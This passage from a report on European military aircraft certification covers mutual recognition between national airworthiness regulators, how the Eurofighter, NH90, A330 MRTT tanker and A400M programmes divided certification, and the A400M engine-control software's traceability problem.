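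Britain accepts two civil regulators, EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration, as certifying authorities without this procedure, because ICAO's standards underlie civil rules worldwide and civil approval systems are comparable to its own. Military regulators have no comparable set of common standards, so Britain has to examine them one at a time.

### The British list of recognised regulators

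The Military Aviation Authority publishes the results in *MAA Recognised Military Airworthiness Regulators* (2026). The edition of 25 August 2026 has 16 entries for 13 countries, and the selection below shows how their scope and dates vary.

| Regulator | Functions that Britain recognises | Valid from | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia (DASA) | All four sections, plus operational processes | 11 August 2026 | 11 August 2030 |
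| Belgium (BMAA) | All four sections | 21 October 2021 | 28 September 2026 |
| France (DGA) | General functions, production and certification | 11 July 2024 | 11 August 2029 |
| France (DSAE) | General functions and upkeep | 11 July 2024 | 11 August 2029 |
| Norway (MAA-NOR) | General functions and upkeep | 24 May 2023 | 24 May 2027 |
| US Air Force (AFLCMC) | All four sections | 28 February 2026 | 28 February 2030 |

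Australia's entry is one of the broadest. It covers aircraft certification, maintenance organisations, the organisations that manage upkeep, technician licensing and the schools that train technicians. It also covers operational processes, which most of the European entries do not. The previous Australian entry began in December 2022 and was due to expire on 30 September 2026, so Britain renewed it about seven weeks early.

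Even this broad entry does not make Australian evidence automatically acceptable. The previous edition, the Military Aviation Authority's *MAA Recognised Military Airworthiness Regulators* (2025), stated this in a footnote and required users to show that the evidence suited the intended British use. The 2026 edition omits the footnote, but the regulator's general guidance still requires further analysis.

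Norway's entry leaves out certification, so a British project could seek to use a Norwegian maintenance approval but could not use this recognition to claim credit for a Norwegian type certificate. France's two authorities have separate entries, so a project that needs French certification evidence and maintenance approvals has to rely on both entries.

The list needs continual updating. Five of the 16 entries in the August edition, those for Belgium, Sweden, Canada, the US Army and the US Navy, were due to expire between 28 September and 30 November 2026. Britain had already extended the Belgian entry by letter. Belgium's recognition of Britain lasts until September 2029, so Belgium could end up recognising Britain without being recognised in return.

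Some recognitions are one-way from the start. Portugal recognises the British regulator for maintenance, but Britain has not assessed Portugal's authority because no British project requires it.

### The F-16 transfers of 2025

Common requirements can also make it easier to transfer an aircraft from one air force to another. The main recent example is the transfer of F-16s to Ukraine and Romania in 2025. *A Common Language for Military Airworthiness* (Simmons, 2026) reports that three national authorities coordinated the certification paperwork through the EMARs. It quotes the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, as crediting the EMARs with "dramatically reducing administrative burden".

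Brekelmans gave the keynote speech at the MAWA Forum's conference in The Hague on 8 October 2025, and the Dutch government published it as *Speech by Defence minister Brekelmans at the Military Airworthiness Conference* (2025). The European Defence Agency's *EDA Military Airworthiness Conference 2025* (2025) reports that he also called the EMARs a shared language and told delegates, "We all speak EMAR."

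The transfers are evidence that authorities can use the common format under wartime pressure, but weak evidence of how much work it saved. The minister's phrase is not a measurement, and Simmons founded a consultancy that advises authorities and companies on the EMARs. A common format makes documents easier to read and compare, but it does not oblige the receiving state to accept the safety judgements in them.

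### How many assessments a group of states needs

Recognition between pairs of states becomes expensive as a group grows. In a group of seven authorities, each has six others to assess, so the total number of one-way assessments is:

7 × 6 = 42.

If each pair of authorities combines its two assessments into one mutual exercise, the 42 one-way assessments become 21 exercises. A common body that assessed each authority once would need only seven assessments. An eighth member would add 14 one-way assessments, but only one assessment by a common body. For all 27 members of the MAWA Forum, the totals would be 702 one-way assessments, 351 mutual exercises or 27 assessments by a common body.

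The British regulator assigns up to five specialists to each recognition and allows up to a year for it. At that rate, 42 assessments would require up to 210 specialist assignments, while a common body would require up to 35. If all seven states followed the British policy on renewal, they would repeat this work every four years.

These totals exaggerate the difference between the systems. Pairing assessments halves the number of exercises but not the number of judgements, since each authority still has to evaluate the other. But authorities can reuse some of the work. Each of the seven can send the same answers to all six partners, and the partners can visit it together. The four Eurofighter states had to make 12 one-way assessments in 2015, but they needed only four sets of answers, and Britain received its three visiting teams in the same month. A common body would save the most work at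 the next stage, where several teams would otherwise review the same answers and write separate reports.

A group can also reduce the number of assessments by choosing a lead authority. If seven states rely on one of them to certify a shared fleet, only six assessments are needed, because each of the other six assesses only that authority. In a similar arrangement, Simmons reports that the Netherlands certifies all the aircraft in a multinational fleet of A330 tankers, which fly on behalf of several nations. Partners in a joint development programme may find a lead authority harder to accept if each has its own industry and requirements. The seven A400M states set up a joint committee instead.

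A common body reduces the number of reviews only if states accept its reports. If each authority reviewed every report again before relying on it, the group would be back to 42 reviews, though shorter ones.

### A joint authority on the civil model

The MAWA Forum's original roadmap ends with a joint European military airworthiness organisation. The Forum's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2015) describes the task only as exploring whether such an organisation would be practical. More than ten years later, the organisation does not exist and its powers remain undecided.

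The forum's model is the Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), the association of European civil regulators that preceded EASA. The regulators established it in 1970 and formalized it with the Cyprus Arrangement of 1990. The forum adapted the Arrangement's principles for its own founding framework. Like the EMARs, the JAA's requirements were not binding. National regulators agreed on them by consensus and then adopted them at home with as few differences as possible.

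Simmons argues that JAA members removed the differences between their rules so consistently that recognition agreements between them became largely unnecessary. He wants military authorities to do the same instead of building an ever larger network of bilateral assessments. Once their rules were nearly identical, a joint organisation could develop from them.

The civil example also supports a less hopeful reading, because European states eventually replaced this voluntary system with EASA, whose rules are binding, and defence ministries have not agreed to do the same. Even if the rules were identical, authorities could apply them differently. They would still need a way to detect such differences, which is part of the purpose of recognition.

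### Outside audits and the sovereignty objection

Outside audits are a more modest proposal than a joint authority. At present, each state declares its own compliance with the EMARs, and other states check that declaration only when they assess the state for recognition. In one version of the proposal, the MAWA Forum would become a military JAA that could audit each authority when it first declared compliance and at regular intervals afterwards. It could issue safety recommendations but could not certify aircraft. Alternatively, the European Defence Agency could take a role like that of ICAO, which audits how well states apply its civil aviation standards.

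NATO has no airworthiness authority of its own, but it already assesses national authorities under its airworthiness policy, using a process based on EMAD R. Its recognition of the British system runs from November 2024 to December 2029. This shows that states will let a common body examine them, but not that they will accept the result in place of their own assessments. Britain, for example, still maintains a separate list.

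The objection to any central body is that military airworthiness is a sovereign responsibility. EMAD R itself treats this as an essential principle and rules out transferring the responsibility to another nation. A government answers to its own public when a military aircraft crashes. If it had to accept a joint authority's certificate, it would remain accountable for a decision it could not change. An auditor might also need secret design data that the state would not share even with allies.

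This is a strong objection to a joint authority with binding powers, but a much weaker one to audits. An auditor that examines procedures and issues recommendations takes no certification decision away from a state, and it needs no more access than the foreign teams that already visit under EMAD R. States can withhold secret data from the audit, as they can from those visits. A state could ignore the recommendations, but if its partners received the audit report, each could withdraw its recognition, and the state's certificates would then lose much of their value abroad.

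## How Eurofighter, NH90 and later joint programmes divide the work of certification

Because no joint authority certifies military aircraft, the partners in each programme must agree who among them sets the certification basis, who judges the evidence, who signs the certificate, and who clears the aircraft for use by each state's forces.

### The Eurofighter's common acceptance

Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain developed the Eurofighter, which the Royal Air Force calls the Typhoon. The NATO Eurofighter and Tornado Management Agency (NETMA) manages the programme for the four governments. Eurofighter's *The Programme* describes NETMA as the single point of contact for customers and governments. The manufacturers own a joint company, Eurofighter Jagdflugzeug GmbH, which coordinates their work. Each system has one manufacturer responsible for its design. For example, a programme briefing published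 by the International Council of the Aeronautical Sciences lists the flight controls under the German partner.

The four states jointly agreed the standards for the aircraft and checked the result through type acceptance. BAE Systems' announcement, *Landmark Achievement For Typhoon As The UK Declares Type Acceptance* (2003), describes this as a contractual process that all four nations undertook. Penney, who covered the programme for Flight International, defined it as the formal acknowledgement that the aircraft meets its specification and is safe to fly. Type acceptance therefore combined qualification and certification in one decision.

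In military programmes, the manufacturer usually sums up its evidence in a declaration of design and performance, which states that the product meets its requirements and sets out any limits on its use. Once the customer accepts it, the declaration serves much the same purpose as a type certificate. On the Eurofighter, the two parties were the joint company and NETMA. Eurofighter (2008) announced that they had agreed type acceptance for Tranche 2, a later production standard, after successful flight tests and the delivery of all the documents.

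The first type acceptance came a year late. The aircraft should have entered service in June 2002, but in June 2003 the national armament directors, who are the senior officials in charge of buying equipment, still had to decide whether it was ready. Penney lists what remained open before their meeting:

- acceptance of electromagnetic trials at Boscombe Down, a British test centre;
- lightning tests at BAE Systems' factory in Warton;
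- repairs to tail fins that the manufacturers had built incorrectly;
- integration of the latest version of the radar.

These were mostly engineering and production problems, so the delay is weak evidence of the drawbacks of having four authorities. It is more revealing that the officials who had ordered the aircraft also decided whether to accept it, seven years before Britain separated its regulator from its purchasing arm.

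### Four national clearances

The armament directors approved the aircraft, and the partners held ceremonies at Warton and at Manching in Germany on 30 June 2003. After acceptance, the aircraft entered service at different times in the four states, with Britain and Germany receiving theirs first. Italian law required Italy to certify the aircraft itself, so its air force expected to wait until late in the year. Italy also documents the two judgements separately. Under the procedure of the Italian airworthiness directorate, DAAA (2015), qualification ends with its own certificate.

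In Britain, further steps followed. Hoon (2003), then defence secretary, told Parliament that officials would first confirm the safety limits for initial flying. BAE Systems' instructors would then train on the aircraft, and Royal Air Force test pilots would make a final assessment before operational testing began. The aircraft would stay at Warton for about 18 months, close to the manufacturer's engineers.

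QinetiQ, a British testing company, spent eight months assessing whether the Typhoon was ready for operations. It submitted its recommendations on 30 April, and the ministry signed the release to service on 13 May, according to FlightGlobal's *Typhoon receives formal release to service certificate*. The signing came more than ten months after type acceptance. The release lifted the restrictive flight limits and let the air force train its own instructors.

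National clearance therefore took substantial work. Type acceptance established that the common design was sound, but each state had to decide what its own crews could do with the aircraft and when.

### Changing the Eurofighter

The partners found changes harder to manage than the original design. Until 2016, all four nations had to agree, step by step, to any change to the weapon system, its operating limits or the type design, so an air force that wanted to replace an obsolete component had to wait for three other governments. ADS Advance's *Eurofighter and NETMA streamline Type and Airworthiness Certification process* (2016) describes the old and new procedures.

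*Benefits of Mutual Recognition in support of the Typhoon programme* (Robinson, 2016) gives the British regulator's account of the reform. In late 2013, ministers from the four states agreed that the existing method could not support the programme. The volume of changes remained high, and the partners were making more and more of them to aircraft already in service. NETMA proposed adopting EMAR 21 in full. The task force that examined the proposal considered it inappropriate and chose the narrower solution of letting approved companies make some decisions themselves.

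At first, this covered only classifying changes and repairs and approving the minor ones. Each state's authority approved the company in its own country for that company's share of the work. The other three authorities accepted each approval under the recognition certificates of January 2016. BAE Systems could then approve a minor change to a part it had designed, without a separate decision from Germany, Italy or Spain.

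In the first months, the companies submitted six such changes. Robinson expected another 30 from BAE Systems by the end of 2016 and eventually about 70 a year from all the companies. If all four states had to agree to each change, 70 a year would require 280 national agreements for minor changes alone. However, six changes are a small sample, and the larger numbers were forecasts.

Major changes still needed an authority's decision, but the states began to share the evidence. NETMA did its own certification work for two major clearances in 2016, and the national authorities could rely on it. They could then use their specialists on the systems for which their own state was responsible, so a staff shortage in one country would not delay the others. Britain also gave Italy and Spain its national evidence for the P1Eb upgrade, and both accepted it.

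Robinson warned that recognition was no "silver bullet", because each regulator still needed enough assurance of its own. The four authorities also had different histories. The German authority inherited more than 40 years of experience in type certification. According to the Military Aviation Authority, that work began after dozens of fatal crashes of the F-104 Starfighter in the 1960s and 1970s and still shapes the German authority's priorities.

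The manufacturers were pleased with the reform but found it laborious. *An Industry View on EMAR Implementation* (Haase, 2016), which speaks for the European industry association, describes a long series of revised procedures, contractual side letters and "bridging documents", each needing agreement from several parties. Even after the authorities had recognised one another, they wanted to take part in their partners' decisions. The association's members would benefit from fewer checks, which helps explain Haase's impatience, but Robinson's remarks on assurance point to the same habit from the regulators' side.

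The four authorities approved the partner companies, but none approved Eurofighter GmbH as a design organisation, which left a gap in the chain of approvals. The states instead planned an international audit of Eurofighter GmbH's coordinating work. This audit matters because no single partner's approval covers the whole aircraft, and some faults arise where one company's system meets another's.

A European Defence Agency pamphlet, quoted in Clark's article in AEROSPACE, estimated that using common procedures from the beginning could save about 10% of costs in the development phase and cut programme duration by up to 50%. The Eurofighter's experience does not test either figure, because the four states introduced their reform more than a decade after type acceptance.

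### The NH90 and its 14 variants

France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands signed the development contract for the NH90 helicopter in 1992. A NATO agency, NAHEMA, manages the programme for them and other states that joined later, and a joint company, NHIndustries, coordinates the manufacturers. The NH90 has two basic versions, one for transporting troops and one for naval operations. *Qualification and certification challenges of multi-national and multi-variant aircraft* (Ernst, 2012) reports that these had become 14 variants for 14 nations by 2012. Customers could choose between two engines and select their own radios, sonar, electronic warfare systems and mission equipment.

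The variants shared a certification basis, which consisted of FAR 29, the American civil code for large helicopters, fixed at one amendment, and additional requirements called qualification review items. These items specified more precisely how to show compliance, or what would count as an equivalent level of safety. The performance requirements were less uniform because each variant had its own additions to the common specification.

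A Qualification Group judged the evidence. It had one representative from each of the four development nations, one from Portugal and one from NAHEMA, which chaired it. The group divided the helicopter into levels and treated each level differently:

| Level | Examples | Who judged the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole helicopter | Handling, crash resistance, safety | The partners jointly |
| Major systems | Structure, flight controls | The partners jointly |
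| Subsystems | Landing gear, rotors, fuel system | National officials, following a jointly agreed plan |
| Single items | Engines, gearboxes | National officials |

This arrangement let the partners examine together how systems interact, without sending every component to an international committee. The states had agreed in their memoranda of understanding to recognise one another's acceptance of qualification documents, and they made the same commitment to the manufacturer in the contracts. A company that had satisfied Italian officials about a gearbox could therefore expect the other partners to accept the result.

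NAHEMA gave final approval on the group's recommendation and issued a declaration of compliance. Each national authority issued its own type certificate, using the declaration as part of the evidence, and could ask for more evidence.

### Delays and disputes over the NH90

FlightGlobal reported that delays in military type certification had held up some helicopters due for delivery in 2008. The manufacturer hoped to deliver as many as 42 helicopters in 2009, including the late ones.

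The naval version caused a further disagreement over timing. The manufacturer proposed a stepped approach that would resolve technical problems and still allow deliveries that year. The Dutch and French navies accepted it in 2008, but talks continued with the Italian navy, whose helicopters had a different engine. Those talks were tied to tests of that engine and of an upgraded transmission at a maximum weight of 11 tonnes.

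The transport version of the NH90 completed its compliance process in November 2011. Al Defaiya's *Development of NH90 Formally Completed* (2011) reports that NAHEMA then issued a declaration covering the helicopter's full range of capabilities. A customer had received the first production helicopter in 2006, in an initial configuration, so the states had been accepting aircraft for five years before the process was finished.

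The number of variants was only one cause of the delays. Aviation Week's *NH90 Industries Struggles To Overcome Delays in Naval Variant Deliveries* mentions certification issues and mission system deficiencies. Still, the manufacturer came to see the number of variants as a problem. Shephard Media's *NHI looks to standardise NH90 programme* describes a programme "hampered by the vast number of different variants" and a plan to offer new customers a single standard. Existing customers continued to order their own equipment, and the German navy received its first Sea Tiger helicopter in December 2025, according to Shephard Media's *NHi's NH90*.

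### Keeping the NH90 variants under control

The authorities set up a second body for the years in service, the Joint Military Airworthiness Authorities NH90 (JMAAN). Its "primary authorities" are those of France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, and each assesses design changes by the manufacturer in its own country. The lead authority for a change gathers any contributions from the others and issues a recommendation. Each customer's authority then decides whether to approve the change for its own variants.

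Suppose a Dutch company redesigns a part that several variants share. The Dutch authority examines the evidence once, and the other authorities can rely on its recommendation. But a state that has fitted different equipment near that part may need extra analysis, and no other member can force it to install the change. JMAAN has, in Ernst's words, "no legal power on its own".

The authorities also wrote a common rulebook, JMAAN-21, and used it to approve the design organisation. Each state's authority led the audit of its own manufacturer, and an international team with four lead auditors and six observers audited NHIndustries, the coordinating company. NHIndustries received its approval as a design organisation in 2010. The Eurofighter states declined to approve their coordinating company in this way. According to a NAHEMA presentation, the NH90 states decided in 2016 to replace their own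 rules for these approvals with EMAR 21.

Ernst wrote in 2012 that the joint procedures reflected the "least common denominator" of the national rules, that coordination took effort, and that NAHEMA had no power to direct the primary authorities. He thought complex changes might again require something like the old Qualification Group.

Eleven years later, Haase (2023) called the cooperation a success in *An Industry View on the Benefits of Cooperation and Recognition* and suggested that it could help solve some of the MAWA Forum's difficulties. He also noted that its main limit is that NHIndustries' approval applies only to the NH90. Partners in a new programme would therefore have to build a similar structure again.

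### A tanker fleet under Dutch authority

The multinational tanker fleet has a much simpler arrangement, because one state certifies every aircraft. Its members jointly bought the Airbus A330 MRTT, a tanker and transport based on an airliner, but did not jointly develop it. The Netherlands and Luxembourg launched the fleet in 2016, and Belgium, the Czech Republic, Germany and Norway joined later. Al Defaiya's *Airbus Military A330 MRTT Gets Certification* (2010) reports that INTA, the Spanish aerospace institute, had already presented Airbus with a military certificate in October 2010.

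These states did not have to negotiate a certification basis while engineers were still designing the aircraft. They could rely on a chain of existing approvals, which Haase sets out:

1. EASA certified the original airliner, and EASA or the American civil regulator certified the engines.
2. EASA certified the structural changes for the tanker, with some of the military systems switched off.
3. INTA assessed the active military systems, including air-to-air refuelling.
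4. The customer's military authority issued its own certificate.

The Dutch authority carries out the last step in certifying the shared fleet. NATO owns the aircraft, but the Netherlands registers them, as the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *NATO tanker fleet now officially deployable anywhere in the world* (2023) explains. According to Stals (2023), in *Management of the Multinational Multi Role Tanker Transport Fleet under MAA-NLD oversight*, the Dutch authority issued the military type certificate and approved the multinational unit to operate and maintain the aircraft, and it licenses the pilots and mechanics. The first aircraft arrived at the end of June 2020. By 20 July, Dutch certification had cleared it for training flights (Jennings, 2020).

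The lead state delegates some of its oversight. INTA oversees Airbus's design organisation on behalf of the Dutch authority, and Spain's armament directorate does the same for production and some maintenance. This help is important because the Dutch authority is small. In 2023 it had about 55 full-time posts, 17 of them in airworthiness and certification, and the tanker programme paid for an extra post in that section.

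The lead state also does not have to be the largest user. Early planning figures from the Dutch authority, MAA-NLD, gave the Netherlands 2,000 flying hours a year and Luxembourg 200. Germany, then only a possible member, was expected to need 4,000 to 5,000. Germany could therefore become the largest user of aircraft that another state certifies. Stals suggests that states might accept this because a country that leads one programme can rely on its partners when they lead others.

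Members keep some control over how they use the fleet. Before a tanker refuels a new type of aircraft, the authorities of the tanker's state and the receiver's state have to cooperate on a clearance. A Dutch certificate for the tanker cannot by itself establish that another country's fighter can refuel from it safely. By October 2023 the authorities had cleared the F-16, F-35A and Eurofighter, among others, while work on the Rafale and Gripen continued.

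When states bought the same tanker separately, they created more work for Airbus. Haase reports that several authorities examined the same company for different purposes, and that the procedures for producing the same airworthiness document differed. In 2021 Spain issued a military type certificate that covers all the customers' versions. According to Haase, the customers can now use repairs approved under the Spanish system without further approval.

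The shared fleet has since become fully operational. Airbus (2026) reports that earlier in the year NATO declared it ready for refuelling, transport and medical evacuation worldwide. This shows that several states can operate under one state's certificate, but only for an aircraft whose design was largely settled before they joined.

### The Eurodrone and the GCAP fighter

In two newer programmes, governments and companies have settled how they will manage development. OCCAR, the European agency that manages the A400M, signed the Eurodrone contract with Airbus in February 2022 for Germany, France, Italy and Spain. Britain, Italy and Japan signed a treaty in December 2023 to create a joint government organisation for their fighter project, the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP). In 2025 their manufacturers formed a joint company, Edgewing, to design the aircraft.

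These decisions do not determine who will certify either aircraft. NETMA and NAHEMA manage contracts for their member states, but neither can issue a type certificate as a national authority can. Neither the Eurodrone nor the GCAP fighter has a type certificate yet, so they provide no evidence of how well a newer division of the work performs.

The four Eurodrone states can at least start from the EMARs, since all of them belong to the European Defence Agency. The GCAP partners, including Japan, could use EMAD R to assess one another as the Eurofighter states did, preferably before design changes accumulate.

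### Four arrangements compared

The programmes suggest a trade-off between saving work and keeping national control. Speed is harder to rank because correcting a fault involves two decisions, whether to ground the aircraft and whether to approve a repair. A state that certifies its own aircraft can ground them without asking anyone, but a repair for the whole fleet may need approval from every partner. The ratings below are judgements based on how each arrangement works, not measurements.

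| Arrangement | Example | Duplicated work | Speed of correction | Each state's power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate national certification | A330 MRTTs that states bought individually, before the common Spanish certificate | High: each authority reviews much of the same evidence | Fast for a national grounding, slow for a common repair | Full |
| Joint assessment with national certificates | NH90; the A400M follows a similar pattern | Moderate: partners share the technical review, but each state completes its own certification | Fast for a national grounding; a common repair needs one main assessment and several approvals | Full, though a state that refuses a change may have to support a different version |
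| Lead state | Multinational MRTT fleet | Low: one authority certifies the fleet and can use other authorities' work | Fast if the lead authority has enough staff | Little over the certificate; a state can still decline to use the aircraft |
| Supranational certifier | EASA for civil aircraft | Lowest: one body certifies the design for all member states | Fast: one decision applies in every member state | None over the civil certificate; states keep control of military flights |

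## The A400M's civil certificate and its engine-control software

EASA certified the A400M in a civil configuration, and the partner states then built on that result in their own military certification. The A400M is a four-engine turboprop transport designed for long-distance cargo flights and landings on rough airstrips. On 27 May 2003, OCCAR signed a contract with Airbus Military for 180 aircraft, for a total of more than 20 billion euros. The customers were Belgium, France, Germany, Luxembourg, Spain, Turkey and the United Kingdom. The contract required civil certification, which was unusual. Airbus Defence & Space's *Airbus Military A400M receives full civil type certificate from EASA* (2013) calls the A400M the first large military transport designed and certified to civil standards from its inception.

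### Why the partner states wanted a civil certificate

Military transports share airways with airliners on long flights. The older Transall transports used these routes under exemptions from the civil rules, but these exemptions could become harder to obtain in later decades. A civil certificate would let the A400M use the routes without exemptions. Masseret and Gautier (2009), two French senators who investigated the programme when it was already years late, give this as the certificate's purpose in *conditions financières et industrielles de mise en œuvre du programme A400 M*.

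The parties disagreed about who had wanted the requirement. The French defence ministry told the senators that the manufacturer had asked for it because it was not used to military qualification. The manufacturer replied that the states could not agree on common military criteria. The senators recorded both versions without choosing between them. The dates give the manufacturer's version some support, because neither the MAWA Forum nor EMAR 21 existed in 2003. The partners therefore had no common European military text to adopt, while the civil codes were already available.

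The requirement for a civil certificate made the aircraft heavier, because it brought in civil rules on crash resistance and on seats in the cargo hold. One witness told the senators that a navigation unit could never meet the civil rules, because the United States encrypts the military GPS signal and the makers could not document that part of the system. EADS, then the parent company of Airbus, pointed out that the C-17, the C-5 and the Transall had no civil certificate and that the C-130J had only a partial American one. The ministry answered that the civil rules applied only when the A400M had to behave like a civil aircraft.

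### What EASA could judge

EASA assessed the aircraft against CS-25, its code for large aeroplanes, and another code for operations in poor visibility. Engines and propellers have their own codes, CS-E and CS-P, and their own type certificates. The aircraft's data sheet, EASA (2015), lists 13 findings of equivalent safety and 26 special conditions for features such as the electrical flight controls, a head-up display that serves as a primary instrument, and landing gear that can lower and raise the parked aircraft. The engine needed no special conditions or findings of equivalent safety, and its data sheet, EASA (2021), lists only CS-E and an American rule on initial maintenance inspection.

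Delay affected which edition of the rules applied. Airbus Military applied on 24 April 2003, but the reference date for the aircraft's requirements is 18 September 2007. The engine's application dates from June 2003, and its reference date is in December 2009. Such gaps can occur because civil applications expire, as they do under EMAR 21.

None of the 26 special conditions deals with dropping cargo or parachutists, refuelling other aircraft, or automatic flight at low level. EASA left the military uses to the military authorities. The civil certificate does not cover ordinary transport work either, because it allows only the two pilots on board and no load in the cargo hold. The data sheet gives "NONE" as the serial numbers of aircraft that may be built to the civil design.

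The civil A400M is therefore a reference design that no air force flies. The certificate was still useful because a civil authority had examined the structure, flight controls, engines and handling. EASA described the civil configuration as the baseline for the military version, so the military authorities could focus on the equipment and uses the armed forces would add.

### What the civil rules require of software

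An engine-control computer (FADEC) sets an engine's power from the pilot's command and stored engine data. Each A400M engine has two such computers. One controls the engine and, unusually, the propeller. The other monitors critical functions in case the first fails. Masseret and Gautier put the software at 275,000 instructions, compared with about 90,000 for the A380 airliner or the Rafale fighter.

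The civil standard for such software at the time was DO-178B. It centred on traceability, a documented link from each requirement to the code that fulfils it and the test that checks it.

The aircraft's data sheet allows the propellers to reach 948 revolutions per minute in an accidental overspeed. In a hypothetical example based on this limit, engineers would first write a general requirement that the FADEC must keep the propeller below this speed. They would then derive a detailed requirement, such as that the FADEC must reduce the fuel flow within a fixed time once the speed passes a lower threshold. A programmer would write the code, and a tester would simulate an overspeed and record the result.

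An auditor can then follow the links in either direction to find requirements that nobody has tested and code that no requirement calls for. Such code may do something unexpected in flight.

Running the engine for a long time cannot replace this record. Suppose that engineers run it for 2,000 hours without a dangerous failure. Even if software failed at random, the usual statistical bound (at 95% confidence) would show only that the failure rate is below about:

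3 ÷ 2,000 = 1.5 × 10⁻³ per hour.

This is more than a million times the civil limit of 1 × 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic condition. The engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure to reach that limit by testing alone. A test also reveals only the errors that its circumstances trigger. All four engines on an A400M use the same software, so one error could affect all of them at once.

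### How Europrop lost the paper trail

Rolls-Royce of Britain, Snecma of France, MTU of Germany and ITP of Spain formed Europrop International to build the A400M's engine, the TP400. MTU was responsible for the engine-control (FADEC) software. Europrop had agreed in its contract with Airbus to follow the civil rules.

In May 2009, Europrop's president, Nick Durham, explained to reporters in Seville why the software had no certificate. According to *A400M Delayed by Paperwork Blunder*, Europrop and EASA had reviewed the evidence together in late summer 2008 and found that "whilst everything worked, we couldn't clearly show that". Under time pressure, the engineers had kept to the military practice of validating software by operating it. Their records were sufficient for military approval but did not show traceability through the stages of development.

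Durham says Europrop agreed to the right process and then failed to follow it. AIN (2009) is harsher, reporting that Europrop had made no provision at all for the civil certification of the FADEC. Either way, management did not notice for years. According to the senators, this was because none of the four companies had authority over the others until June 2007 and EADS did not supervise the consortium closely enough.

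The gap stopped the aircraft from flying because the first A400M was to carry a civil registration, so EASA had to approve its first flight. Airbus said in a statement that EASA wanted assurance that the combination of airframe and engines was safe to take off. For the FADEC, the developers had to show at least that they were complying with the DO-178B process, starting with the traceability of the top-level requirements.

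A C-130 test aircraft had been flying with a single TP400 since December 2008, so its crew still had three proven engines if that one failed. An A400M crew would depend on the new software for all four engines.

Reporters asked Durham why Airbus had not sought a waiver to begin flight tests with the existing software while engineers prepared a traceable version. He replied that he was not the right person to answer, but that Europrop would have needed a traceable engine eventually. Safran, Snecma's parent company, told the senators that the missing documents would not necessarily have prevented a first flight on a conventional military programme.

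Europrop more than tripled the FADEC workforce, to over 200 engineers, and took specialists from other projects, which suffered. By June 2009 it was about to deliver the final software to a ground test rig in Toulouse, according to AIN's *TP400 nears Fadec trials, certification*. The repair therefore produced a new software release as well as new documents, though it is unclear how much of the code changed.

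### How much delay the software caused

Under Airbus Military's contract with the engine makers, the engine and its FADEC were due to be certified by 30 October 2007. In October 2008, Europrop told Airbus Military that the software would not be ready for certification until June 2009, 20 months late. EADS considered even this optimistic, because flight tests would probably lead to further changes. Masseret and Gautier therefore put the certification delay at about two years and attribute the first flight's two-year delay to it.

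The states could cancel the programme and recover their payments if the first flight was more than 14 months late. The flight was due in January 2008, so they could have done this from the spring of 2009. It took place in late 2009, roughly in line with the senators' estimate.

Airbus Military had already admitted a six-month delay on the airframe, and it told the senators that the final engine was late too, by more than a year. The FADEC delay concealed both. If the software had been ready on time, the engine would still have delayed the first flight by more than a year, so on these figures the software problem added less than a year.

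The FADEC's effect on deliveries is even less certain. EADS expected to deliver the first aircraft three years late and the first full-capability version four years late. The senators suspected that other electronics, especially the navigation systems, were partly responsible for the three-year delay. They concluded that the FADEC had no effect on the date of the full-capability version. They also noted that, in its public statements, EADS stressed the engine consortium's responsibility.

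### From the engine certificate to the full type certificate

EASA issued its approvals over nearly two years:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 6 May 2011 | Type certificate for the TP400 engine |
| 22 March 2012 | Type certificate for the propellers, made by Ratier-Figeac |
| 30 April 2012 | Restricted type certificate for the aircraft |
| Mid-2012 | Reliability flights stop after 160 of the required 300 hours |
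| 13 March 2013 | Full type certificate for the aircraft |

In May 2009 Durham hoped the engine would be certified by the end of that year, but certification came well over a year later than that. By then the engine had run for more than 12,000 hours, about 8,000 of them in the A400M flight test programme. EASA reports that the engine had also passed bird-strike, ice and water tests.

The A400M's first certificate was restricted because Airbus Military had not yet completed the reliability flights. According to EASA's *The Agency grants initial type certificate to Airbus Military for the A400M* (2012), it was granted on 3 May, when the agency's director presented it in Toulouse, and the full certificate was expected in mid-2012.

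During the flights, instruments then repeatedly detected metal chips in the oil of one engine, and Airbus Military suspended the programme. Europrop traced the chips to a cracked cover plate in the propeller gearbox. Defaiya's *Airbus Military to Deliver First 4 A400M in 2013* (2012) reports the manufacturer's statement that the crack did not affect the engine's full capabilities. Even so, Europrop redesigned the plate and took back the test aircraft's engines and all the production engines to replace it. Airbus Military also had to agree a new flight plan with EASA before resuming.

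EASA issued the full certificate after more than 300 hours of these flights. One item remained open, a temporary deviation from the requirements for engine and fuel-system alerts, which is still in the data sheet of December 2015.

### A paperwork failure or a check that worked

On one reading, the software episode was a paperwork failure, and Europrop took engineers away from other projects to document a system that already worked. The senators wrote that the problem was with the FADEC's certification, not the FADEC itself. Safran reported that the engine and its FADEC fully met their specifications in more than 2,500 hours of ground tests. Neither Durham nor the senators mention any dangerous error in the code.

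The companies that built the engine-control software were also vouching for it, and their main evidence was a kind of testing that cannot reveal rare errors. The software was new, unusually large and the work of a consortium that had long lacked a leader. It had worked so far, but EASA could not tell from that whether it was sound or had errors that had yet to appear. Withholding approval was therefore reasonable, even if the code later proved correct.

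The delay in finding the problem is harder to defend. Europrop applied for its certificate in June 2003, but the missing record was not found until more than five years later, about ten months after the software should have been certified. Engineers can record the links between requirements, code and tests with fairly little effort as they work, but reconstructing them afterwards took a team of 200. An early audit by Europrop, Airbus or EASA could have revealed the problem while it was still small.

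Senator Gautier thought civil certification was a heavy but necessary constraint, while Senator Masseret, speaking personally, called it excessive. The cracked cover plate is clearer evidence for the value of EASA's process, because the reliability flights exposed a physical defect in an engine that already had its certificate. The equivalent evidence for the software would be a list of the errors that engineers found while rebuilding the record, but neither Durham nor the senators provide one.

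## The A400M's military certification by a seven-nation committee

EASA's type certificate of March 2013 covered the A400M only with two pilots and an empty hold. The seven partner states still had to decide whether the aircraft could safely carry troops and drop cargo, and whether Airbus Military had met the contract. They gave both questions to a single Certification and Qualification Committee (CQC), which examined the evidence and made a recommendation. Each state then certified the aircraft for its own forces.

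### The members and their working groups

Each of the seven states had one representative on the committee, so Luxembourg, which had ordered a single aircraft, had as many as France. A chief engineer from the DGA, the French armaments directorate, chaired the committee. According to Theatrum Belli's *Certification militaire de l'A400M*, its main task was to check that the aircraft met the military safety requirements and achieved the performance that Airbus Military had presented.

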